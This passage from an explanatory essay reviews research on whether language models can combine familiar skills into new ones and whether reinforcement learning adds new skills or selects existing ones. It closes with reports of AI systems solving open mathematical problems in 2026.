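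In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used the counting argument to reach a more favourable result. They asked chatbots for a few sentences on a random topic that displayed several randomly chosen skills. Asked for a text about duelling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics, GPT-4 described victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". For sets of five skills, the researchers estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers combined skills and topic in a way that appeared nowhere in its training text. They found no similar evidence for any other model of the time.

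### Different sequences that do the same thing

All those models are long out of date, but studies of newer ones also disagree. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how researchers choose test problems.

Their problems consist of *modules*, which are simple functions that change a string of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Two more modules each join a pair of strings, and one of these modules also drops repeated letters. The model receives a sequence of modules and some letters, and must apply the modules in order and give the result.

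The researchers trained models on some sequences and tested them on others. *Direct* models learned only from final answers, while *step-by-step* models also learned from the result after each module. Most of the models were very small, with three layers.

Some sequences look different but do the same thing. Sort followed by mode always gives the same answer as mode followed by sort, since rearranging letters doesn't change which is the most frequent, and a single letter is already in order. Pruthi and colleagues call this *composition equivalence*. Two sequences F and G are equivalent over a set of inputs S if

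F(x) = G(x) for every x in S.

For a training set A and a test set B, the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training is

δ = (sequences in B equivalent to at least one in A) / (all sequences in B).

Suppose a test contains ten unseen sequences, seven of which are equivalent to sequences from training. Then δ is 70 percent, and only three of the ten are new combinations that compute a new function. The other seven are new instances of familiar functions, so a model that recognized them would score 70 percent even if it couldn't join modules in any new way.

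### What happens without the equivalences

The clearest test used six modules that each swapped every letter for another according to a random table. Because the tables were random, two different sequences of modules would almost never do the same thing, and the researchers found no duplicates when they compared the sequences on 1,000 strings. Direct models scored zero on unseen sequences of every length from two to six modules, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

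The researchers then added a module that does nothing, and the direct models became nearly perfect too. The addition made many test sequences the same as training sequences except for the position of the blank step, but a blank step can't teach a model how to combine the other steps.

For the modules such as sort and filter, the researchers varied the share of equivalent sequences gradually. These are the direct models' scores on unseen sequences of six modules:

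| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy stayed below the share of equivalents partly because seeing one equivalent sequence was often not enough. In the tests with random tables, models needed to see about four or five sequences from an equivalent group before they could handle the rest.

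These figures depend on a loose definition of equivalence. In this experiment, the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if their results matched on just 1 percent of inputs. On sequences with no trained equivalent, direct models scored 28 percent when the researchers raised the threshold to 50 percent, and 84 percent when they raised it to 95 percent.

That may not be real generalization, because a sequence that misses the 95 percent threshold can still match a trained one on 90 percent of inputs. A model that computed the trained function would get all of those inputs right. At every threshold from 25 percent up, the models scored below the threshold, so copying the closest trained function could explain their scores.

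### Where the parts appeared in training

Equivalence doesn't explain everything, because step-by-step models also fail some tests. Pruthi and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to *module coverage*, which is how well the training sequences show each module in the same positions and next to the same neighbours as in the test.

They measure the mismatch with a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one position in the sequence, it is

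D = Σ P_test(m) × log[P_test(m) / P_train(m)],

where the sum runs over all modules m, and P is the share of sequences with m in that position. The researchers average D over all positions. It is zero if the shares match exactly. A module that comes first in 10 percent of training sequences but 40 percent of test sequences contributes 0.4 × log 4, or about 0.55, to the sum for the first position.

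As this divergence rose, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Skewing the training sequences also left fewer distinct sequences, which could have caused the drop by itself. So the researchers trained other models on the same number of distinct sequences without the skew. For modules such as sort and filter, the effect of coverage shrank but did not disappear.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) similarly found that image generators' ability to produce new combinations depended more on the number of different combinations in training than on the total number of examples.

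With modules such as sort and filter, equivalences also meant that step-by-step models sometimes reached the right answer despite writing wrong intermediate results. The random tables allowed no such shortcuts, and there the final answers were right exactly as often as the full working. A test that marks only the final answer can therefore overestimate how well a model follows the steps.

### The same effect in real programs

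Pruthi and colleagues also tested how well Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, predicts the output of programs in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The benchmark contains several people's solutions to the same problem, so programs that look quite different can compute the same function.

The researchers chose nine functions with six solutions each. They gave the model the same total amount of extra training each time, but included four of the six solutions for either none, five or all nine of the functions. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the model had trained on other solutions for the same function, and barely rose otherwise. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the functions' names with random strings, so the model was not just linking names to answers.

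The model did improve on a few functions, including minLength, without seeing any other solution. The researchers could not control for every resemblance between real programs, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains.

The direct models' result of zero is weak evidence about what frontier models can combine. The main experiments used only a handful of toy functions, always in a single line with no branches. A twelve-layer model and a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma showed similar trends, but both are small. Frontier models also usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them more like the step-by-step models. The result is much stronger evidence that a test can make a model look as if it combines parts when it doesn't.

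### What "unseen" means in a benchmark

In most benchmarks of this kind, a problem counts as unseen if its particular sequence of steps did not appear in training. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a problem should count as unseen only if it requires a function that no training example computes. A school arithmetic question with new names and numbers, for instance, usually still requires a familiar calculation.

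The difference can change what a score means. If a model scores s on a test, and a share δ of the problems have equivalents in training, its accuracy on the remaining problems is at least

(s − δ) / (1 − δ).

If δ is 70 percent, meaning that 70 percent of the problems need no new function, a model that scores 80 percent must have solved at least a third of the problems that do need one. A model that scores 65 percent might have solved none of them. Outsiders can rarely calculate δ for a frontier model, but they can check whether a benchmark's designers looked for equivalent problems or only for matching text.

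Some designers try to limit the overlap. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles built from 28 ways of changing shapes on a grid, chosen so that none would be systematically equivalent to a combination of others. There are 28⁵, or about 17 million, possible sequences of five steps. Small models with about a million parameters did well on the sequences they had trained on but consistently failed on new combinations. Some sequences are probably still equivalent, since moving a shape up and then sideways has the same result as moving it sideways and then up.

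### Parts that have met before

Two accounts from 2026 try to explain when models can produce combinations that really are new. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training has to show the model how parts fit together, but not every complete arrangement of them. The parts are *skills*, which are operations such as reversing a string, and *routing mechanisms*, which determine which earlier results go into the next step.

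The researchers prove, for a simplified mathematical model of reasoning, that a model that has learned the separate parts can combine them correctly in a new problem if training included a compatible example of each connection between parts in that problem. For example, a student who has substituted an expression into an equation in one exercise and solved the resulting equation in another may manage a longer problem that needs both steps, provided that each step receives the kind of input it received before.

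This would greatly reduce the number of examples that training has to cover. A list of 1,000 skills gives 999,000 ordered pairs, compared with more than 8 trillion sets of five. If only neighbouring pairs mattered, a model could prepare for all those sets by practising fewer than a million pairs. The theorem requires training to cover more than pairs, because several parts may meet at the same point, but the reduction could still be very large.

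To test the idea, Kong and colleagues used 24 skills for changing strings and 10 routing mechanisms. They first trained a language model on three-step worked solutions. They then gave it reinforcement learning, which can produce new combinations because the model tries out its own solutions. One version practised single skills, and another practised three-step problems. They tested the models on four-step problems with combinations that no version had seen.

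| Training after the worked solutions | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Single skills | 14.8% |
| Three-step problems | 42.6% |

Practising combinations helped far more than practising the parts. Some of that advantage may come from extra practice, since a three-step problem exercises three skills and a single-skill problem exercises one. Even the best version failed more than half of the test problems, which were only one step longer than those it had practised.

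Another experiment is harder to explain by the amount of practice alone. The researchers removed eight of the 24 skills from the reinforcement learning stage. Putting them back as isolated exercises did little to improve the model's performance on longer problems that used them, but putting them back as parts of combinations recovered much of the lost accuracy. Removing one routing mechanism had a similar effect, which short combinations that used the mechanism largely reversed.

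The same pattern can appear when models work from examples in a prompt, without further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. The models then had to do both, for example turning "Rich Humble" into "Proud Poor".

More examples of the separate tasks usually made the models worse at the combined task, while more examples of the combined task helped. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points when the number of examples of each separate task rose from two to 30. The models often did only one of the two tasks, as if they had matched the question to the wrong group of examples. They apparently had both skills but failed to identify the question as one that required both.

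### Familiar pieces of an unfamiliar whole

In the other account, software around the model does part of the work. This software, called a *harness*, splits up work, calls tools and checks results. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that a good harness can divide an unfamiliar task so that each request to the model looks familiar. They call such a task *locally in-distribution*.

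Their main example is the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the code can send pieces to fresh copies of the model. To count how many of 10,000 messages are spam, for example, the model could write a loop that sends the messages to copies in small batches and adds up their counts. The same loop works for 100,000 messages, and no copy reads more than one batch.

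The researchers trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on short versions of six tasks, both with and without this harness, then tested it on longer versions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Test length compared with training | Model alone, before → after training | With the harness, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 64 times | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | 2–8 times | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
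| LongBench Pro | 8 times | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 8 times | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4 times | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 16 times | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The largest gain, on MRCRv2, overstates the case for combining skills because the task involves finding items hidden in texts of 2 to 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than the model alone could handle. Ordinary code also accounted for much of the performance on some tasks. When the researchers let the model write code but not call copies of itself, the trained model still scored 0.56 on MRCRv2 and 0.84 on GraphWalks, which involves following links in a network. It scored 0.00 on OOLONG, where it needed the copies to read and label many short entries.

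Some of the learning also carried over to other subjects. In OOLONG's training examples, the model sorted questions by type. On a longer test about spam, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 0.36 to 0.56 with the harness and from 0.32 to 0.36 without it.

The transfer was much weaker when new tasks called for a different way of dividing the work. For a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the same kind of training on short tasks raised the average score on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5, and three of the eight scores fell slightly. Training on artificial tasks designed for these benchmarks raised the average to 58.5. But the researchers had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to work out a suitable way of dividing each kind of task and to build the artificial tasks around it, so the trained model did not have to discover the method.

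Joining whole tasks was also difficult. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that this trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time, then gave it four in a row, with each answer unlocking the next task. If joining the tasks added no difficulty, it should have completed about 0.975⁴, or 90 percent, of these chains, but it completed 55.2 percent. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the figure to 47.2 percent, while training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5 percent. As in the experiments by Kong and colleagues, the model needed practice in joining parts it already had.

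The researchers call a request "locally in-distribution" if a model can reasonably answer it, whether or not similar requests appeared in its training. This definition has a weakness, because if every piece that a model solves counts as familiar, no success could show that it had solved an unfamiliar one. The researchers' results show that dividing a task into solvable pieces works, but not that the pieces resemble the training data.

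The two accounts still weaken premise 2 for new combinations. Skill at short, familiar problems can carry over to long problems that no model has seen, if the model or its harness finds a suitable way to divide them. Coding agents did something similar when they used Python to write programs in Brainfuck. But finding the right division may be the hardest part of a problem that needs a new kind of idea.

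### When a part is missing

A task may also need a part that the model doesn't have. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested this by training a model on basic skills for one-dimensional data, such as a list of numbers, and then asking it to build k-d trees, which are data structures that organize points in space. Building them requires splitting a group of points along a chosen dimension, an operation the training had not covered. The basic skills did not transfer strongly to this task.

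Programmers have used the operation for decades, and it was missing only from that training, so the model could have learned it from examples. When a problem needs a new kind of idea, no such examples exist, and the model would have to come up with the missing part itself.

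## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or selects existing ones

A model that lacks a part it needs might find it during reinforcement learning, because there it learns from its own attempts and not only from text that people wrote. Programs that play Go discovered new strategies this way. Researchers disagree about whether language models do the same. Some think reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. If so, this training cannot take a model beyond the patterns it already has, which would support premise 2. Others think it can teach a model new skills.

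### Learning from checked answers

The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The checker usually does not evaluate the reasoning that led to the answer.

Many experiments use a method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets the score

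A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none is better than the average, and the method gives them all a score of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from such problems, although they are the ones it most needs to learn from. Even if the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight will include a success.

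### Measuring reach with pass@k

To find out whether training extends a model's reach, researchers compare the trained model with the *base model*, the version from before reinforcement learning. They give both many attempts at each problem and compare pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

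A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. If training raises the single-attempt success rate to 60 percent, a 60-fold increase, pass@256 rises only to almost 100 percent.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and the trained model always solves 60 of them but never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 1 percent on average and the trained model solves 60 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model's average rises to 92 percent, while the trained model still solves 60 percent.

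### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to competition problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

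In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. In the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

Some of these base-model successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time, and 1,024 guesses about 64 percent of the time. Guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models' answers vary more.

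Lucky guesses don't explain most of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Base models also caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a guess is unlikely to work.

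Smaller studies have produced similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, and 23.5 percent of its individual attempts were correct, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. Longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning, but the model gained much more from learning to format its answers.

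The same can happen with new combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared models that had only imitated correct answers with models that had imitated them and then gone through reinforcement learning. It used four tests, including the SCAN commands from Lake and Baroni's work. On SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score from 11.0 to 23.9 percent. With ten attempts, the scores were almost equal, at 23.8 percent without reinforcement learning and 24.4 percent with it.

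On two of the other tests, reinforcement learning did change the models' wrong answers, which contained fewer fragments that were common in the training data. Ten attempts is a small number, but the result shows that a higher score on unseen combinations doesn't always mean a model can solve a wider range of problems.

### Training on pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion by including problems that the base model could hardly solve. They first taught 25 functions that change strings to Llama 3.1 8B, using meaningless names such as "func_16" so that the model could not guess what the functions did. They then trained it further without showing the definitions again. The test combined functions that the model had not practised in this second stage.

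| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on pairs of functions also solved about 15 percent of problems with four functions. Before this training, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored that the functions were combined. Afterwards none did, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong.

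The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown. In that model, practice on strings raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 percent. A model without those basics failed completely.

With more attempts, the base model caught up on one- and two-function problems, as in the work by Yue and colleagues. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier study found no new skills partly because the base models could already solve its problems, which left little need for new ones.

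However, a growing lead does not prove that a skill is new, because making a rare solution common can produce the same growth. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises its chance to 4 percent per attempt. The trained model's lead would grow from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 90 with 1,024, then almost disappear by 30,000.

### Skills that appear late

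It is also hard to know what a model like Llama had already learned about combining functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch. They pretrained it on examples of strings of letters changing according to fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens.

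On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too much space, so the model needed shortcuts, which pretraining had not included. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a".

The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It learned the shortcuts slowly. Those that replace a sequence of steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps only after about 12,500.

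A model that imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stopped improving. A successful attempt can contain invalid steps, and imitation copies those too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that turn up more often in failed attempts.

A short training run could therefore miss skills that a longer one would produce. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for only 500 to 1,000 steps and saw no new strategies. Their arithmetic problems suited either working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models that had seen only one strategy in worked examples levelled off at about 50 to 60 percent accuracy on longer problems, while models that had seen both learned which to use and reached at least 95 percent. But the training also penalized the model for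 moving far from its starting point, which would have discouraged new strategies.

One of the programming models Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps. Step counts are only roughly comparable, because the amount of practice per step varies widely. More training is not always enough, since pass@256 fell as training continued in Yue and colleagues' own run.

The token limit weakens the result from Abdulsalam and colleagues. The hard problems used the same rules as the easy ones, so the base model might have solved some of them step by step if it had been allowed more tokens. Training may have taught the model to solve problems in fewer tokens rather than to solve problems it couldn't have solved at any length.

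They also tested Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits under a similar limit. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. It also learned that "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" equals X, because the part in brackets is always false. Nobody had shown it this shortcut and no training problem had required it, though the idea is closely related to shortcuts it had practised. It applied the new shortcut correctly to seven of nine circuits.

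### What "already in the base model" means

In principle, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, including proofs that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given astronomically many attempts. Saying that a solution is "in" the base model is therefore only useful if the number of attempts is stated. Yue and colleagues used up to about 1,000, which is practical for researchers. If a solution has a probability of one in ten billion, researchers would not find it in any practical number of attempts, and it makes little sense to say that training merely selected it.

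Training can still make such a solution common by making each of its steps more likely. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. The whole solution then appears once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each choice to 90 percent, the whole solution appears in about 35 percent of attempts. Making each choice nine times as likely therefore makes the whole solution about 3.5 billion times as likely. This may be one way for a model to acquire the "nose" for promising directions that Gowers thinks models lack.

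The model has to make each choice at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. For a step that appears in a share p of attempts, Kong and colleagues prove that the step's share among successful attempts exceeds p by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(a − b),

where a is the success rate with the step and b is the success rate without it. If a step appears in 1 percent of attempts, and those attempts succeed 50 percent of the time compared with 10 percent for the rest, the step appears in about 4.8 percent of successful attempts. Training can build on that difference. If p is zero, or so small that the step never turns up in practice, there is nothing to build on.

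### Instances, combinations and kinds

For new instances, the two sides mostly agree that reinforcement learning makes a model much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. That can matter a great deal even if the range of problems it can solve stays the same. When an automatic check such as a crash detector is available, someone can run a weak model hundreds of times and keep the one attempt that works. The single-attempt score matters most when there is no such check, because nobody knows which attempt to keep.

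The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of new skill combinations a model can produce in a practical number of attempts, but only if the model already knows the separate skills and training rewards it for combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, models were trained separately on each skill in a pair, and in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that practice on single functions did not teach models to combine them. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

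Even successful training can leave gaps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on the arithmetic game Countdown could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models first learned expressions that split the operations evenly between the left and right sides, and still struggled when most of the operations were on the right.

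It is less clear whether the ability to combine parts comes from reinforcement learning. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* tested models on writing programs in a language with 119 basic operations, which the base model could not do at all. It concludes that the models learned to combine operations during supervised training, when they imitated worked solutions. If that holds more widely, the selection view could be right about reinforcement learning even though training as a whole adds skills. Premise 2 is about what the finished model can do, so it would be weaker for new combinations whether the ability came from supervised training or reinforcement learning.

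None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning producing a new kind of solution. The shortcuts Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are compressed versions of known steps. When problems in *OMEGA* needed a different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Help from a stronger model can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They also tried three rounds of training that each began by showing the model worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. But the solutions came from a teacher that could already write them, and no such teacher exists for a problem that needs a new kind of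 idea.

These results are weak evidence about the limits of frontier models, because the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters and most had 8 billion or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a frontier model unless its developer releases the version from before reinforcement learning. Open problems are a more direct test, because no published text contains the answer for a model to select.

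## Open problems AI has solved in mathematics and computer science

A model may solve an open problem with familiar methods, so how new the solution is depends on where its ideas came from.

Many such results appeared suddenly in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis and a central conjecture about computation. Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

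### A weaker Riemann hypothesis, from known ideas

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend from ordinary numbers to points on a plane. The points that matter are those where the function equals zero. They lie in a vertical strip between horizontal positions 0 and 1, and they determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the predicted number. Riemann thought that they all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2.

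Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function only in a region at the edge of the critical strip that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*. The prediction for the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, which has about 1.8 × 10²² primes below it, this bound is about 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 10¹².

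Experts have examined this proof more closely than most of the others. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but the model instead found hidden connections between existing ones. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. Leech and colleagues note that the model also proved a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. But the model's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

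On this evidence, the result is a new combination of known ideas. It also counts against premise 3, that the capabilities that matter need new kinds of idea, because experts had wrongly thought this problem needed new concepts. Forecasters therefore can't rely on expert opinion to identify which problems a model that combines known ideas will fail to solve.

### The full hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what.

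The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. In its simplest form, the method limits the number N of points that satisfy some condition by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them, and zero m times over at each. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

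N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

The limit gets tighter as the number of repeats grows. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method did not carry over to ordinary primes.

Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and then found the matching setting for the real problem. This led him and Claude to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repeat of a zero. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were dozens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

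The human contribution resembles the "nose" for a promising direction that Gowers suspects models lack. But AI may also have supplied part of the starting point, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result on Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that he did not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in guiding AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but that it was surely some of both.

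It is too early to say how new the central idea is. The original proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that on a very early look the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in two large areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page draft guide that reduces the argument to 13 statements in classical terms but does not yet prove them. The proof is at least a new combination on a huge scale. The chain of lifts may turn out to be a new method, but so far the main description of it comes from Alpöge, who helped find it and works for the company that makes Claude.

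### An unfamiliar code

The Unique Games Conjecture is a stronger candidate for a new kind of result. It concerns problems like giving each person in a crowd a hat in one of k colours, under rules that each link two people. Under each rule, the colour of one person's hat determines the colour of the other's. If every rule can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find, because each hat determines the next. The conjecture says that this is no longer true when a few rules have to fail, and that with enough colours it is extremely hard even to tell a crowd in which 99 percent of the rules can be satisfied from one in which at most 1 percent can.

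Proofs in this area typically encode a proposed solution in a redundant code, so that checking a few random places will probably reveal an error. The standard choice is the long code, and the short code is a more compact alternative. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, wrote in messages he published the day after the release that the AI proof uses neither and instead "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively.

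Moshkovitz spent years trying to prove the conjecture, so she is well placed to notice an unfamiliar code. She had favoured a different code, the half-space code, and still thought it might give a more natural proof. But her messages record a first reading, and she complained that the paper's citations were often irrelevant. A specialist might still trace the construction to earlier work.

People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread. The new code still counts against premise 2, because the model did more than finish the plan a leading expert had in mind.

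### Leaving the expected route

Several other results also departed from the approach people had been taking. One is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools needs about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables. Since about 1990, researchers had been refining one family of faster methods, but had lowered the exponent by less than 0.01, to about 2.37. OpenAI's model found a method that needs about n^(9/4) steps, which Aaronson says takes "a completely different approach". Ignoring constant factors, which can be large, the new method takes about a third as many steps as the earlier n^2.37 methods when n is 10,000.

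Another result answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation when the solutions must be whole numbers. The question remained open for fractions because nobody had found a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the model proved, without such a formula, that no algorithm exists for fractions either. The proof depends on two of the model's other new results from OpenAI's release.

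The third concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a matrix. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly because the minus signs allow short cuts. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that nothing similar works for permanents, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any fixed power of n. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the calculation needs at least about

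exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

steps for some constant c. The power of n on the right grows with n, though very slowly, so it eventually passes any fixed number. OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and so gives a slightly weaker bound.

The different bounds suggest that the two companies' systems did not find exactly the same argument. The success of two separate systems also makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that either argument uses a new kind of idea. Both systems may have benefited from the same recent work. In October, OpenAI's model had already improved a related lower bound for the permanent from about n² to about n³.

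### Records and proofs that followed a known plan

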